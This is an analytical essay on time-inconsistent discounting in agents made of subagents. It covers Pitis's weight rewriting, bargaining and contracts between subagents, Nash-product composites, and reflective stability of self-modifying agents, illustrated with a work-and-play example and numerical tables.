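One cautious rule uses no single discount rate and instead judges each plan by whichever discount function makes it look worst. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) describes it as one of three rules that Chambers and Echenique proposed in 2018. An agent whose subagents have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 would refuse to lose 10 today in order to gain 15 tomorrow, because it would apply the factor 0.5. It would also refuse to gain 10 today if that meant losing 15 tomorrow, because it would then apply 0.9. Whenever its subagents disagree about a change of this kind, the agent makes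 no change.

| Rule for factors 0.9 and 0.5 | Discount factor of the whole | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Changing weights | 0.70 at first, rising towards 0.90 | Time invariance |
| Dictator | 0.90 or 0.50 | The other subagent's influence |
| Agreement under every subagent's factor | 0.90 or 0.50 | Some changes that all subagents want |
| Agreement of all subagents at all dates | Above 0.50 with the same tastes, above 0.90 with different ones | Some changes that all of today's subagents want |
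| Agreement about single dated rewards | 0.67 | Some streams that all subagents want |
| Averaging equivalent dates | 0.83 | Maximising expected discounted value |

A constant rate is less useful to the work-and-play agent than the table suggests. If the whole discounts both goods by the same factor and keeps its weights fixed, it compares play with work the same way every day, so it always plays or always works, depending on its weights, not the discount factor. With equal weights it always plays, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. To play once and then work forever, it needs weights that change.

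### What the agent must remember

An agent with changing weights has to track how far they have changed. A standard reinforcement learner has no place for this information, because its rewards are Markovian. It could store its whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Pitis solves the problem by adding one number per subagent to the agent's state. Each number starts at 1. At every step, the agent multiplies it by that subagent's discount factor and divides it by the whole agent's discount factor, then uses the result to scale the subagent's reward.

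If the whole's discount factor is 0.9, the work subagent's number stays at 1 and only the play subagent's number changes:

| Date | Play subagent's number | Scaled reward for play | Scaled reward for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

An ordinary exponential learner with these rewards plays once and then works for ever.

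Pitis's theorem allows the whole to have a discount factor other than 0.9. For example, the agent could keep the weights adding up to 1, which makes the factor rise from 0.70 towards 0.90. This choice doesn't affect what the agent does from any given point, because it scales all the subagents' rewards equally. It matters only for comparing situations the agent reaches through different histories, and Pitis treats how to compare them as an open normative question. For an agent with separate goals, then, the relative weights determine behaviour, and the whole's discount rate is partly a convention.

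If the subagents' factors are constant, the agent can calculate all these numbers from the time since the rewrite. Pitis also allows the factors to depend on the situation and the action, in which case the agent must update the numbers as it goes. Losing the numbers undoes the rewrite, so an agent whose numbers return to 1 every morning procrastinates just as it did before.

### Better by whose standard?

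Today's self chose the rewrite because it is an improvement by that self's standard. The rewritten later selves will also approve, but only because the rewrite gave them preferences that favour the plan. Judging the rewrite by the preferences they would have had without it is more informative. Each self's value below counts only what happens from its own date onwards.

| Plan | First self | Second self | Every later self |
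|---|---|---|---|
| Always play (no rewrite) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.00 |

The rewrite is a Pareto improvement over no rewrite because every self gains. Playing once is also a Pareto improvement over always working, because it helps the first self and harms no other. But Pareto comparison doesn't rank playing once against playing twice, because the first and second selves disagree about which is better. The first self gets its preference because it makes the change. If the agent had waited a day to rewrite itself, the second self would have got its preference instead.

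If every self counted equally, the agent would play more. Playing on the second day means the first self loses 0.02 and the second self gains 0.20. Playing on the third day means the two earlier selves lose about 0.14 in total and the third self gains 0.20. On the fourth day, the earlier selves would lose more than the fourth self would gain, so the total is largest when the agent plays three times and then works forever.

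Counting selves equally is harder when plans differ forever. Pitis cites results showing that no rule over an endless future can both treat all generations equally and accept every change that benefits some and harms none. Giving every self a positive weight does not help much either. The weights must have a finite sum, so some initial group of selves holds almost all the weight.

The long-run view is a different standard, which for a β–δ agent uses δ alone to discount and leaves out the extra weight on the present. By this standard, the rewrite is an improvement but not the best plan. In the savings model with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, the rewritten agent consumes 8.1% of its wealth in the first period and 5% from then on, while the best plan is to consume 5% from the start.

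The long-run view is a weighted sum of the values of all the agent's selves, in which each self's weight is (1 − β)δ times the previous self's. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the weights are 1, 0.285, 0.081 and so on. Today's self values a reward tomorrow at 0.665, and tomorrow's self adds 0.285, for a total of 0.95, which is δ. Today's self therefore has just over 70% of the total weight even in the long-run view.

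*Inequality and Social Discounting* (Farhi and Werning, 2007) gives a reason not to let the first self's standard govern forever. The paper studies families whose members care about their descendants and whose tastes vary unpredictably. If welfare depends only on the first generation, inequality grows without limit under the efficient allocation and everyone's consumption falls towards zero. The paper therefore also considers welfare functions that value later generations directly.

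Whether the impatient subagent's weight can fairly decline is a separate question from how to count the selves. Millner and Heal imagine twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A time-consistent planner divides it equally and leaves them alone. A time-invariant planner returns ten years later, finds that Ada has spent most of her share, and gives her some of Bertha's savings so that the twins have equal amounts again. Millner and Heal expect most people to side with Bertha, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

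They see a stronger case for time invariance, at least as a description of what happens, when a new group of people makes each decision, as when a country's successive generations decide how much oil to extract. A composite agent's subagents exist at every date, like the twins, but its selves take control one after another, like the generations.

Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent gradually forgets its earlier weights. At each step, the new weights are a mixture of the ones that consistency requires, with share η, and fresh starting weights, with share 1 − η. If η is 1, the first self governs for ever, and if it is 0, every self acts for itself. Pitis tested this on a version of the work-and-play agent that comes to prefer playing once every ten periods, with the change spread over its first ten steps:

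| η | What the agent does | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 periods, then plays every tenth | 3.198 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 periods, then plays every tenth | 3.105 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 periods, then every tenth | 2.932 |
| 0 | Plays for 5 periods, then every tenth | 2.635 |

With η = 0.98, the first self gives up only 0.002 because it cares very little about anything more than 50 periods away. The later selves eventually get to act on their new preferences.

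## Whether the impatient subagent would consent

Every self of the work-and-play agent gains from the rewrite, but its play subagent loses. The play subagent's value falls from 1.00 under endless play to 0.50, while the work subagent's rises from 0 to 2.70. The selves approve because the work subagent's gain is much larger than the play subagent's loss.

An agent that adds up its subagents' values doesn't need their consent, but a composite agent could instead give each subagent a veto over changes. Even without vetoes, asking whether each subagent would consent is one way to test whether a rewrite treats them fairly. Pitis doesn't discuss vetoes, so the bargaining figures for this agent are illustrations calculated from the example's rewards, not published results.

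### What happens without a deal

Whether a subagent would consent to a deal depends on what it would get without one. Suppose the deal is to play for some number of days and then work forever. The table shows which numbers of days would leave neither subagent worse off than under a given default.

| What the agent does if there is no deal | Value to the play subagent | Value to the work subagent | Days of play that neither would veto |
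|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays | 1.00 | 0 | None |
| Alternates, starting with play | 0.67 | 1.42 | 2 to 7 |
| Tosses a coin every day | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1 to 6 |
| Alternates, starting with work | 0.33 | 1.58 | 1 to 6 |
| Always works | 0 | 3.00 | None |

If the default is to alternate, starting with play, the play subagent still vetoes the rewrite's plan of playing once, because that plan is worth 0.50 to it and the default is worth 0.67. But both subagents agree to playing twice and then working, which is worth 0.75 to the play subagent and 2.43 to the other. Under the defaults in the first and last rows, one subagent already gets the most it can, so any change makes it worse off.

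The subagents' preferences don't determine which default applies. If the agent will otherwise go on as before, the default is endless play, and the play subagent refuses. If the selves already keep a rule of working every day, backed by the threats described earlier, the default is daily work, and the work subagent refuses to give up even one day. If the subagents had been taking turns in control, the default would be alternation.

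When the default is endless play, delaying the start of work makes the play subagent's loss very small:

| Days of play before permanent work | Play subagent's loss | Work subagent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.43 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.05 |

With a delay of five days, the plan is worth 0.97 to the play subagent, so an extra benefit worth just over 0.03 would get its consent. The benefit has to be something new, such as making the first day's play about 6% more enjoyable, because the play subagent already has every day under the default and can't be offered more.

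*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* makes the general point with two people, Alice and Bob, who must divide some tokens that are worth more to Bob. Splitting the tokens looks efficient if tokens are all they can divide. But both could do better with a binding agreement that gives Bob all the tokens and Alice a fair share of the money.

If the subagents could make payments of any size, and each payment lowered the giver's utility by exactly as much as it raised the receiver's, they would always agree to play once and then work, because that plan has the largest total utility. The default would affect only who pays whom. If the default were endless play, the work subagent would pay at least 0.50 to switch every day after the first to work. If it were endless work, the play subagent would pay at least 0.30 to switch the first day to play.

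### Selling the distant future

Under alternation, the agent plays on days 0, 2, 4 and so on. In the deal that replaces alternation with two days of play, the play subagent gives up day 2 and all its later days in return for day 1.

| | Play subagent | Work subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 becomes a day of play | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Days 2, 4, 6 and so on become days of work | −0.17 | +1.28 |
| Net change | +0.08 | +1.01 |

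The play subagent trades an endless series of days for a single day because it values the whole series at only 0.17. The work subagent values the series more than seven times as highly.

If the subagents were equally patient, this trade could not help both of them. Each would get some percentage of the most it could have, and the two percentages would always add up to 100. With different discount factors, alternation gives them 67% and 47%, and playing twice before working gives them 75% and 81%. In *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) showed that in two-player games, trading payoffs across time typically lets players with different discount factors reach outcomes that no mixture of the single-round payoffs could give them.

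People find such trades without much difficulty. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) had pairs of participants play a game repeatedly. If they coordinated, one player received 6 points and the other 1, and their choices determined which. If they didn't, both received nothing. The researchers simulated discounting without making anyone wait, by giving each player a fixed chance after every round that later rounds would still count towards their pay. A 30% chance produces the same incentives as a discount factor of 0.3. The players could chat before each game but not during it.

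When one player had a discount factor of 0.3 and the other 0.9, nearly all pairs gave the impatient player the 6 points for the first two or three rounds and the patient player the 6 points from then on. Switching after two rounds is the most efficient and is worth 7.9 points to the impatient player and 50.5 to the patient one, compared with 6.9 and 33.7 if they took turns, starting with the impatient player. When the discount factors were 0.3 and 0.4, trading offered less gain and most pairs took turns, though a substantial share still traded.

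These players had a stronger reason to agree than the play subagent does when its default is endless play, because they got nothing if they failed to coordinate.

### Why the deal must be irrevocable

The impatient subagent gets what it was promised first. After the two days of play, the agent owes it nothing more, and the subagent would like to renegotiate. On day 0, it valued the play it was giving up from day 2 onwards at 0.17, but on day 2 it values the same play at 0.67, and the extra day it received in return is in the past.

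The play subagent has already used what it got in the exchange and would now like to take back what it gave up. The impatient twin in Millner and Heal's example is in the same position after spending her half of the inheritance. This isn't present bias, because the play subagent discounts exponentially and never changes its ranking of plans for the days ahead.

If the subagents can reopen the deal and the default is again to alternate, starting with play, they will agree on day 2 to play twice more and then work. They will do the same on day 4, and so the agent will play forever. The work subagent would get nothing, although it could have had 1.42 by refusing the first deal. If it foresees this, it will refuse, and both subagents will lose the gains from the deal.

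No deal can make the work subagent better off if it depends on the play subagent's continued willingness. Suppose the play subagent can return to the original alternation at any time without penalty. On an even-numbered day, returning is worth 0.67 to it, while a plan that has the agent work that day is worth at most 0.50, even if the agent plays every day afterwards. The play subagent will therefore insist on playing on every even-numbered day, which leaves the work subagent with no more than it had under alternation.

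Lehrer and Pauzner found the same kind of limit in their games. Many trades across time cannot be sustained in any equilibrium, however patient the players are, even though they would leave both players better off than they could make themselves alone. The pairs in the experiment by Agranov and colleagues faced an easier problem. After the impatient player's turn, that player received 1 point for cooperating and nothing for breaking the pattern alone. The patient player still had to trust the impatient one to accept the low payoff later.

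*Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency* (Marín-Solano, 2022) compares two assumptions economists have made about what follows a disagreement when agreements aren't binding. Its players may discount at different rates. Under one assumption, players who fail to agree never cooperate again. At every date, the resulting agreement is better for every player than non-cooperation, so nobody wants to leave it. But the threat of never cooperating again is hard to believe if the players can still talk.

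*A time consistent dynamic bargaining procedure in differential games with heterogeneous discounting* (Castañer, Marín Solano and Ribas Marí, 2021) makes the other assumption, that a disagreement lasts only a moment because new talks can start immediately. This makes the threat credible, but as Marín-Solano points out, it no longer guarantees that every player does at least as well as without cooperation.

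Under the second assumption, the work-and-play agent's subagents can negotiate only over today's action. One wants play, the other wants work, and neither can offer a later day in exchange, so the agent takes the default action every day. To trade, the subagents must be able to bind the agent's future actions. A rewrite can do this if the play subagent cannot later reverse it.

### Contracts between subagents

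*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a composite agent as a committee whose members can each veto any change. If one member prefers pepperoni on a pizza and another prefers mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever topping it has. Nobody can exploit it through a cycle of trades, but a single utility function can't represent its preferences between the two toppings. Wentworth argued that such committees may describe people and markets better than single utility maximisers do.

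Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of such a committee have reason to sign a contract that turns them into a single utility maximiser. In their example, John and David share a pizza and rank three toppings differently:

| | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
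| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. Before any offers arrive, they could agree that John will allow the first swap and David the second. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can make each promise apply with a probability chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both prefer.

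Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee with vetoes is unstable whenever such a contract is available. The members still have to bargain over which contract to sign, and they fail to improve their position only if the bargaining breaks down.

The argument came from Nate Soares, who put it to Wentworth in a conversation reconstructed in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023). One of the examples resembles the problem of the default. A market will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. Whoever stands to lose the dollar would veto the offer after seeing it. If Alice and Bob decide beforehand, both will agree to accept whichever offer comes, even if they can't pay each other afterwards.

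The play subagent's consent can depend on timing in the same way. Suppose the default will be either endless play or endless work, with equal probability, and the subagents don't yet know which. The default is worth 0.50 on average to the play subagent and 1.50 to the work subagent. A contract to play twice and then work is worth 0.75 and 2.43 to them, so both would sign it. Once they learn that the default is endless play, the play subagent would refuse to sign. The contract argument therefore gives no reason to expect consent from a play subagent that already knows it will get its way, because it has no bad outcome to insure against.

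Even when both subagents could gain, several things might prevent a contract:

- **Disagreement over the terms.** If the default is alternation starting with play, any number of days from two to seven is acceptable to both. The work subagent wants two and the play subagent wants seven. Soares accepts that utility functions alone can't settle this and that the parties also need some shared idea of what is fair.
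- **Private information.** If the work subagent doesn't know the play subagent's discount factor, the play subagent can exaggerate its patience. For a start delayed by five days, a factor of 0.5 justifies a payment of 0.03, but a factor of 0.7 would justify 0.28. A work subagent that suspects a bluff might refuse a deal that both would have liked.
- **Different beliefs.** Wentworth and Lorell assume that the members expect the same offers. If the play subagent expects endless play without a deal and the work subagent expects alternation, they may find no terms that both accept, although disagreement about the future also gives them a reason to bet.
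- **Values that change with time.** Wentworth and Lorell say that what a member would give for an option may change as time runs out or news arrives, so the members may have to commit to a policy instead of a fixed ranking. For the work-and-play agent, a fixed ranking of work and play would produce only endless work or endless play. The contract has to specify dates.

In the dialogue, Wentworth replies that many real systems don't make such deals. A pancreas and a thalamus, for example, don't negotiate trades in energy. The same could be true of an artificial agent whose "subagents" are just two reward functions that its designer added together. They have preferences in a formal sense but can't propose or agree to a deal. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this case too, since a designer, evolution or a training process could complete the preferences beforehand. The designer would then have to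 decide whether to rule out changes that the play subagent would veto if it could.

### Composites that maximise a product

A composite agent can multiply its subagents' values instead of adding them or giving each subagent a veto. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over the default. Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022) groups this solution with other methods that tend to maximise a geometric average, or equivalently the expected logarithm, of some quantity. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that multiplying the values instead of the gains assumes that every party values the default at zero.

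With that assumption, the best plan for the work-and-play agent is to play three times and then work forever.

| Days of play before permanent work | Value to the play subagent | Value to the work subagent | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.70 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.43 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.19 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.77 | 1.72 |
| Without end | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

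The product favours the play subagent more than the sum does, because a plan that gives either subagent almost nothing has a very small product. The plan with the largest product also stays the same whatever units each subagent uses to measure value. If the reward for work doubled to 0.6, an agent that added values would never play, but one that multiplied them would still play three times, because doubling one factor doubles every plan's product.

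The subagents' bargaining power matters less than one might expect. It enters the calculation as an exponent on each subagent's value. The best plan has two days of play if the play subagent has a third of the power, and four days if it has two thirds.

The play subagent would accept the three-day plan if the default were alternation starting with play, because the plan is worth 0.88 to it and alternation is worth 0.67. If the default were endless play, it would refuse, since no plan gives it a gain over the default, and under Nash's solution nothing would change. The product of raw values doesn't reflect this objection because it sets the play subagent's fallback to zero.

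Multiplying doesn't remove the preference reversal either. If the agent recalculates the product every morning from that day's values, it concludes each time that it should play for three more days and then work. So it plays forever, and the product is zero, the worst possible result by its own standard.

The reversal happens because the agent resets the subagents' weights. Near the best plan, maximising the product has the same effect as maximising a weighted sum in which each subagent's weight is one divided by its value. In the general form, which Marín-Solano derives, each weight is the subagent's bargaining power divided by its gain over the default. For the three-day plan, this gives the play subagent about 2.5 times the work subagent's weight. A consistent agent would set these weights once and let them drift as the last section described, but an agent that recalculates restores the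 original ratio every day.

The agent can also avoid the reversal by keeping past rewards in the calculation. On day 3, the play subagent has already received 0.88, counted from day 0. If the agent still multiplies the two subagents' values for the whole sequence from day 0, more play would lower the product from 1.91 to 1.85, so the agent starts work as planned.

A similar problem arises with chance. If the agent could choose only between endless play and endless work, both would have a product of zero, but a coin toss between them would be worth 0.50 to one subagent and 1.50 to the other, for a product of 0.75. Because the agent multiplies these values, it strictly prefers the toss to both of its outcomes, which an agent that adds them would never do. If it recalculates after the coin lands, it will want to toss again. To avoid this, it has to treat the toss as part of a policy it has already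 adopted, just as it has to treat the three days of play as a share the play subagent has already received.

Counting past rewards in this way assumes that the play subagents on day 0 and day 10 are one party, so the first can trade away the second's days. The play subagent's exponential discounting supports this assumption, because the two never disagree about how to rank plans for the days they both still face. But if the play subagent of each date were a separate party with its own share of power, permanent work would leave all the later ones with nothing, which would make the whole product zero. The agent could then never agree to work forever, no matter how many days it had already played.

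## Whether the rewritten agent is reflectively stable

Later selves have the same power to change the agent's discounting that the first self had, so a rewrite ends the disagreement between selves only if the later ones keep the new discounting. *Reflective stability*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, defines the property one trait at a time. An agent is reflectively stable in a trait if, when it can edit its own code or build a successor, it will only produce a successor that shares the trait.

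The entry contrasts reflective stability with reflective consistency, which requires only that the agent would approve of a successor like itself. A satisficer, which accepts any plan with a high enough expected value, would approve of building another satisficer. It might also approve of building a maximiser, so it is consistent without being stable. An agent that values only paperclips is stable in that trait, because it would try to build only other paperclip maximisers.

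A present-biased agent has neither property. On Monday, Miller and Yampolskiy's agent objects to a Tuesday self that restarts the formula 1/(1+t) from that day and takes the 16. After the rewrite, all its selves favour the same plan and none can gain by changing the weights, so the rewriting stops. But only the schedule of weights on calendar dates is stable. The discount factor from one day to the next still rises from 1/2 towards 1, and the agent would oppose holding it at 1/2.

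### Trust between selves

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats stability as a relation between an agent's moments. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later moment. This trust depends on which modifications are available.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory acts on the policy it would have chosen before making any observations. Such an agent provably never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided that its results depend only on what it does and not on how it decides. This is because the original agent could do whatever the modified agent would do. The proof uses the same utility function for the agent at all times. A present-biased agent has a different one each day, so the result can apply to it only after the rewrite.

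Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole policy at once and never has to rely on its later judgement. If it chooses one action at a time, it may have a new reason to modify itself. In their example, an agent chooses between a green and a red button, loses its memory of the choice and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it does best to choose red now. It could then gain by changing how it decides, even though its preferences are the same both times, so giving all the selves the same preferences doesn't guarantee that they will coordinate.

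An agent can also trust its successors too much. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies self-modifying agents that reason in formal logic. Some naive ways of reasoning about successors let such an agent put off an important task forever, which is called the procrastination paradox. The work-and-play agent also puts off work forever, but because of its preferences. The logical agent's mistake is in its reasoning, so changing how it discounts would not help.

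### Why stability does not select a discount rate

Some traits can take many values, and an agent with any one of them would want to keep it. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he doesn't want people to die. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to stop wanting paperclips. Both are stable, so we can't use stability to predict which of the two we will get.

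The same is true of discount schedules, because any dated schedule is consistent. Between days 10 and 11, one exponential agent might apply a factor of 0.5 and another 0.99. An agent that fixed its hyperbola to day 0 would apply 0.92. An agent with a "fixed lifetime", as Lattimore and Hutter call it, gives full weight to every day up to some final date and none afterwards, so it would apply 1 until that date. None of these agents has a reason to adopt another's schedule.

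The schedule an agent ends up with depends on its preferences before the rewrite, when it rewrites itself, and whose preferences give way. In the 2012 post, abramdemski, first author on *Understanding Trust*, conjectured that people who accept their later selves' preferences could settle at any discount factor, from very patient planning to living almost wholly in the present. Each would be a fixed point, and outside influences would determine which one a person reached.

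An agent that judges changes by its current preferences would have little reason to resolve the conflict with its later selves by giving in to them. Suppose Miller and Yampolskiy's agent accepts that its later selves will always halve the value of a reward for one more day of waiting, and adopts a constant discount factor of 1/2. On Monday it now values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 7.5, so it agrees with Tuesday's self that it should take the 16. But by Monday's original weights that result is worth 8, the same as if the agent had not modified itself, whereas the dated schedule would have secured 10. Monday's self would therefore not choose the new factor, though habit, training or a designer could produce it, and it would then be stable.

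### The date of the rewrite

Suppose two copies of a hyperbolic agent are identical except that one rewrites itself on day 0 and the other on day 10. The first gives day 10 a weight of 1/11 and day 11 a weight of 1/12, so its discount factor between them is 11/12. The second gives them weights of 1 and 1/2, so its factor is 1/2. If they can have 100 on day 10 or 150 on day 11, the first copy waits, because it values the 150 at 137.5 on day 10. The second copy values the 150 at only 75 and takes the 100.

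| Days compared | Factor of the copy that rewrites on day 0 | Factor of the copy that rewrites on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| 20 and 21 | 0.955 | 0.917 |
| 110 and 111 | 0.991 | 0.990 |

The copies soon almost agree about trade-offs between neighbouring days, but they still disagree about longer ones. The first copy gives a reward in the distant future nearly 11 times as much weight, relative to a reward on day 10, as the second does. Both copies are reflectively stable, though each would like to change the other.

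In the work-and-play example, the disagreement between two such copies never fades. The copy that rewrites itself on day 0 plays once and then works. The other plays on days 0 to 10, and both work from day 11 on. The first copy would choose play over work on day 11 only if that one chance to play were worth more than 193 to the play subagent, while the second would do so if it were worth more than 0.54. The first threshold is 357 times the second, and this ratio stays the same on every later day.

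Both copies would have the same schedule if they counted from a shared date. Miller and Yampolskiy mention the agent's creation as one possible date. A designer could build this in, but an agent that reached day 10 without a rewrite would not choose it. Its day-10 self prefers 100 now to 150 tomorrow, and a schedule that started on day 0 would make it wait. An exponential agent avoids the problem because its discount factor is the same whichever day it counts from.

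### Clocks that run at different speeds

A dated schedule also depends on the agent's clock, so Miller and Yampolskiy's travelling copy could come to disagree with the agent at home after even a short trip. Suppose that an agent fixes its hyperbola to day 0 and sends out a copy at 87% of the speed of light, at which clocks run at half speed. When the copy returns, ten days have passed at home but only five for the copy. Both still follow the original schedule, but the agent at home now multiplies the value of a reward one day away by 11/12, and the copy multiplies it by 6/7. If both are offered 100 now or 112 tomorrow, the agent at home values the 112 at 102.7 and waits, while the copy values it at 96 and takes the 100.

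A fully rewritten agent would not travel to escape its schedule, but it might still have a reason to slow its clock. A reward due on day 100 at home has a weight of 1/101 if the agent stays there. If it travels at 87% of the speed of light until then, only 50 days pass for it, so the weight is 1/51, almost twice as large. Tying the schedule to a clock at home would remove this incentive, but the agent would then need a reliable way to read that clock.

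Software agents on Earth could have the same problem. If two copies measure time by counting processing steps, their counts will drift apart when one runs on faster hardware. An agent restored from a backup may also resume with an old count. If the count returns to zero, the agent goes back to demanding 200 tomorrow in place of 100 today. A rewritten agent would therefore want to protect its clock as well as its discount function. Two exponential agents with the same discount factor can agree about tomorrow even if their clocks show different dates, as long as the clocks now run at the same speed.

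### Agents with short horizons

Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that don't care about the long run. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses an agent that imitates a human and cares only about the present step (a discount factor of 0). In theory, it would never imitate badly now to make its task easier later. For example, it would not give a person a simple plan just because the person would be easier to imitate while carrying it out.

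Such an agent has no reason to rewrite its discounting or to resist a rewrite, because its later selves' choices don't matter to it. It would accept either a successor like itself or a long-term planner, so it is reflectively consistent but not stable. If an accident or another program turned it into a long-term planner, it would have a reason to stay one.

An agent that always cares about the next ten steps has a reason to rewrite itself. At step 1 it cares equally about steps 1 to 10, but the self at step 2 will also care about step 11 and may give up something at step 10 for it. The self at step 1 can prevent this by fixing the window to steps 1 to 10. But after step 10 the agent will be indifferent to everything, so its behaviour will be arbitrary.

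The first self gains nothing from making the change permanent. It would do just as well if the old rule returned at step 11 and the self at that step fixed its own ten-step window. If no reward exceeds 1, the first self can gain at most 9 from the rewrite, because it already controls the first of its ten steps. If making the rewrite would lose it more than 9 in reward, the rewrite is not worthwhile for it, however much later selves would benefit.

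Lattimore and Hutter note that looking only a fixed number of steps ahead does little harm if the number is large enough. For example, an agent that would otherwise discount exponentially with a factor of 0.95 ignores only 0.6% of the total weight if it looks 100 steps ahead.

### What the rewrite leaves unsettled

The weights in a composite agent's schedule cover only the subagents it has at the time. If a designer adds a new one on day 10, consistency doesn't determine how much weight it should get. By then, the work-and-play agent's weights have fallen from 1 each to 0.35 for work and 0.001 for play, so a newcomer with a weight of 1 would get 74% of the total. If the agent had instead rescaled its weights to keep work at 1, the same newcomer would get 50%, even though rescaling wouldn't have changed any of the agent's earlier choices. The rewritten agent would also rather keep the newcomer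 out, unless the agent gained something in return, because the newcomer's influence could only pull it away from its current plan.

The existing subagents may also renegotiate the deal. On day 2, the agent as a whole is content with its schedule, but its play subagent would get 1.00 instead of 0 if it could restore the original weights and have the agent play forever. In Demski and colleagues' terms, stability depends on which modifications are available and who can make them. If the rewrite merges the subagents into one decision-maker, the play subagent's preference has no effect. If each subagent can still edit the weights or veto the agent's actions, the schedule is not stable.

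A third problem, unrelated to discounting, arises when a composite multiplies its subagents' expected values. Such a composite violates independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom that an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A. The composite can reverse its plans even if all its subagents are equally patient.

Suppose a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, the first of the agent's two subagents gets 4 and the second gets 0. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between option A, worth 2 to each subagent, and option B, worth 1 to the first and 3.5 to the second.

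| When the agent judges | Product with A | Product with B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2.5 × 1.75 = 4.4 | B |
| After tails | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 3.5 = 3.5 | A |

Before the toss, B makes up for the chance that the second subagent will get nothing. After tails, that chance is gone, so the agent prefers A. No discount function can remove this reversal, because the example involves no discounting. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) gives further examples of preferences that are time-inconsistent because they are not linear in probabilities. One is valuing a gamble by its mean and variance, as many investment models do.

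An updateless agent would avoid the reversal by following the policy that looked best before the toss. It would choose B after tails, even though A then looks better. An agent that breaks the independence axiom therefore needs to change its decision rule as well as its discounting.

### Sharing control with later selves

Pitis argues that consistency shouldn't determine what an agent does over a long horizon, because preferences change and the present generation shouldn't have to carry out its ancestors' wishes. The first self loses little by giving up control of the distant future. If the work-and-play agent plays once and then works for 30 periods, its first self is better off than if the agent always worked, whatever it does afterwards.

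The simpler of Pitis's two proposals is N-step commitment, in which the agent resets its subagents' weights every N steps. Each reset lets a new self make the plan for the next N steps. The work-and-play agent then plays once every N periods, on the day of the reset:

| Steps between resets | Value to the first self |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 3.04 |
| 30 | 3.19 |
| 50 | 3.198 |
| No resets | 3.20 |

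With 30 steps between resets, each self that makes a new plan also gets 3.19, instead of the 3.00 it would get under a permanent rewrite. Some of the selves in between are worse off. The self four days before a reset does worst, at 2.83, because it cares little about the coming play but does care about losing a day's work.

Historical discounting, which mixes a share η of the old weights with fresh ones at every step, avoids these sudden resets. Pitis notes that if η is high enough and preferences don't change, the agent plays once and then works forever. If the composite agent uses the work subagent's discount factor of 0.9, η must be above 0.9 for this to happen. With η at 0.8, the agent plays for two days before it starts to work. With η at 0.6 or below, the present self's view counts for so much that the original problem returns and the agent plays forever.

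Historical discounting also preserves some of the impatient subagent's influence. With η = 0.95, the play subagent's weight settles at about 11% of the work subagent's instead of shrinking towards zero. However much time has passed, one chance to play can outweigh a day of work if it is worth more than 2.8 to the play subagent. Under the full rewrite, this threshold is already about 38,000 on day 20.

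Neither scheme is fully stable, because the first self would still prefer complete control, though it would gain little from it. Resets every 30 steps lower the first self's value by only about 0.013, and historical discounting with a high η can lower it by even less. The agent would leave the scheme in place if removing it meant losing more value than this.

### Consequences for alignment

Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers who can choose an AGI's utility function to pick one with time-consistent preferences, which would "somewhat simplify the alignment problem". An inconsistent AGI is harder to predict, and its values don't even match those of its own future self. They argue that a utility function that emerges unpredictably from an AGI's code will almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. One based on human preferences could inherit people's inconsistency.

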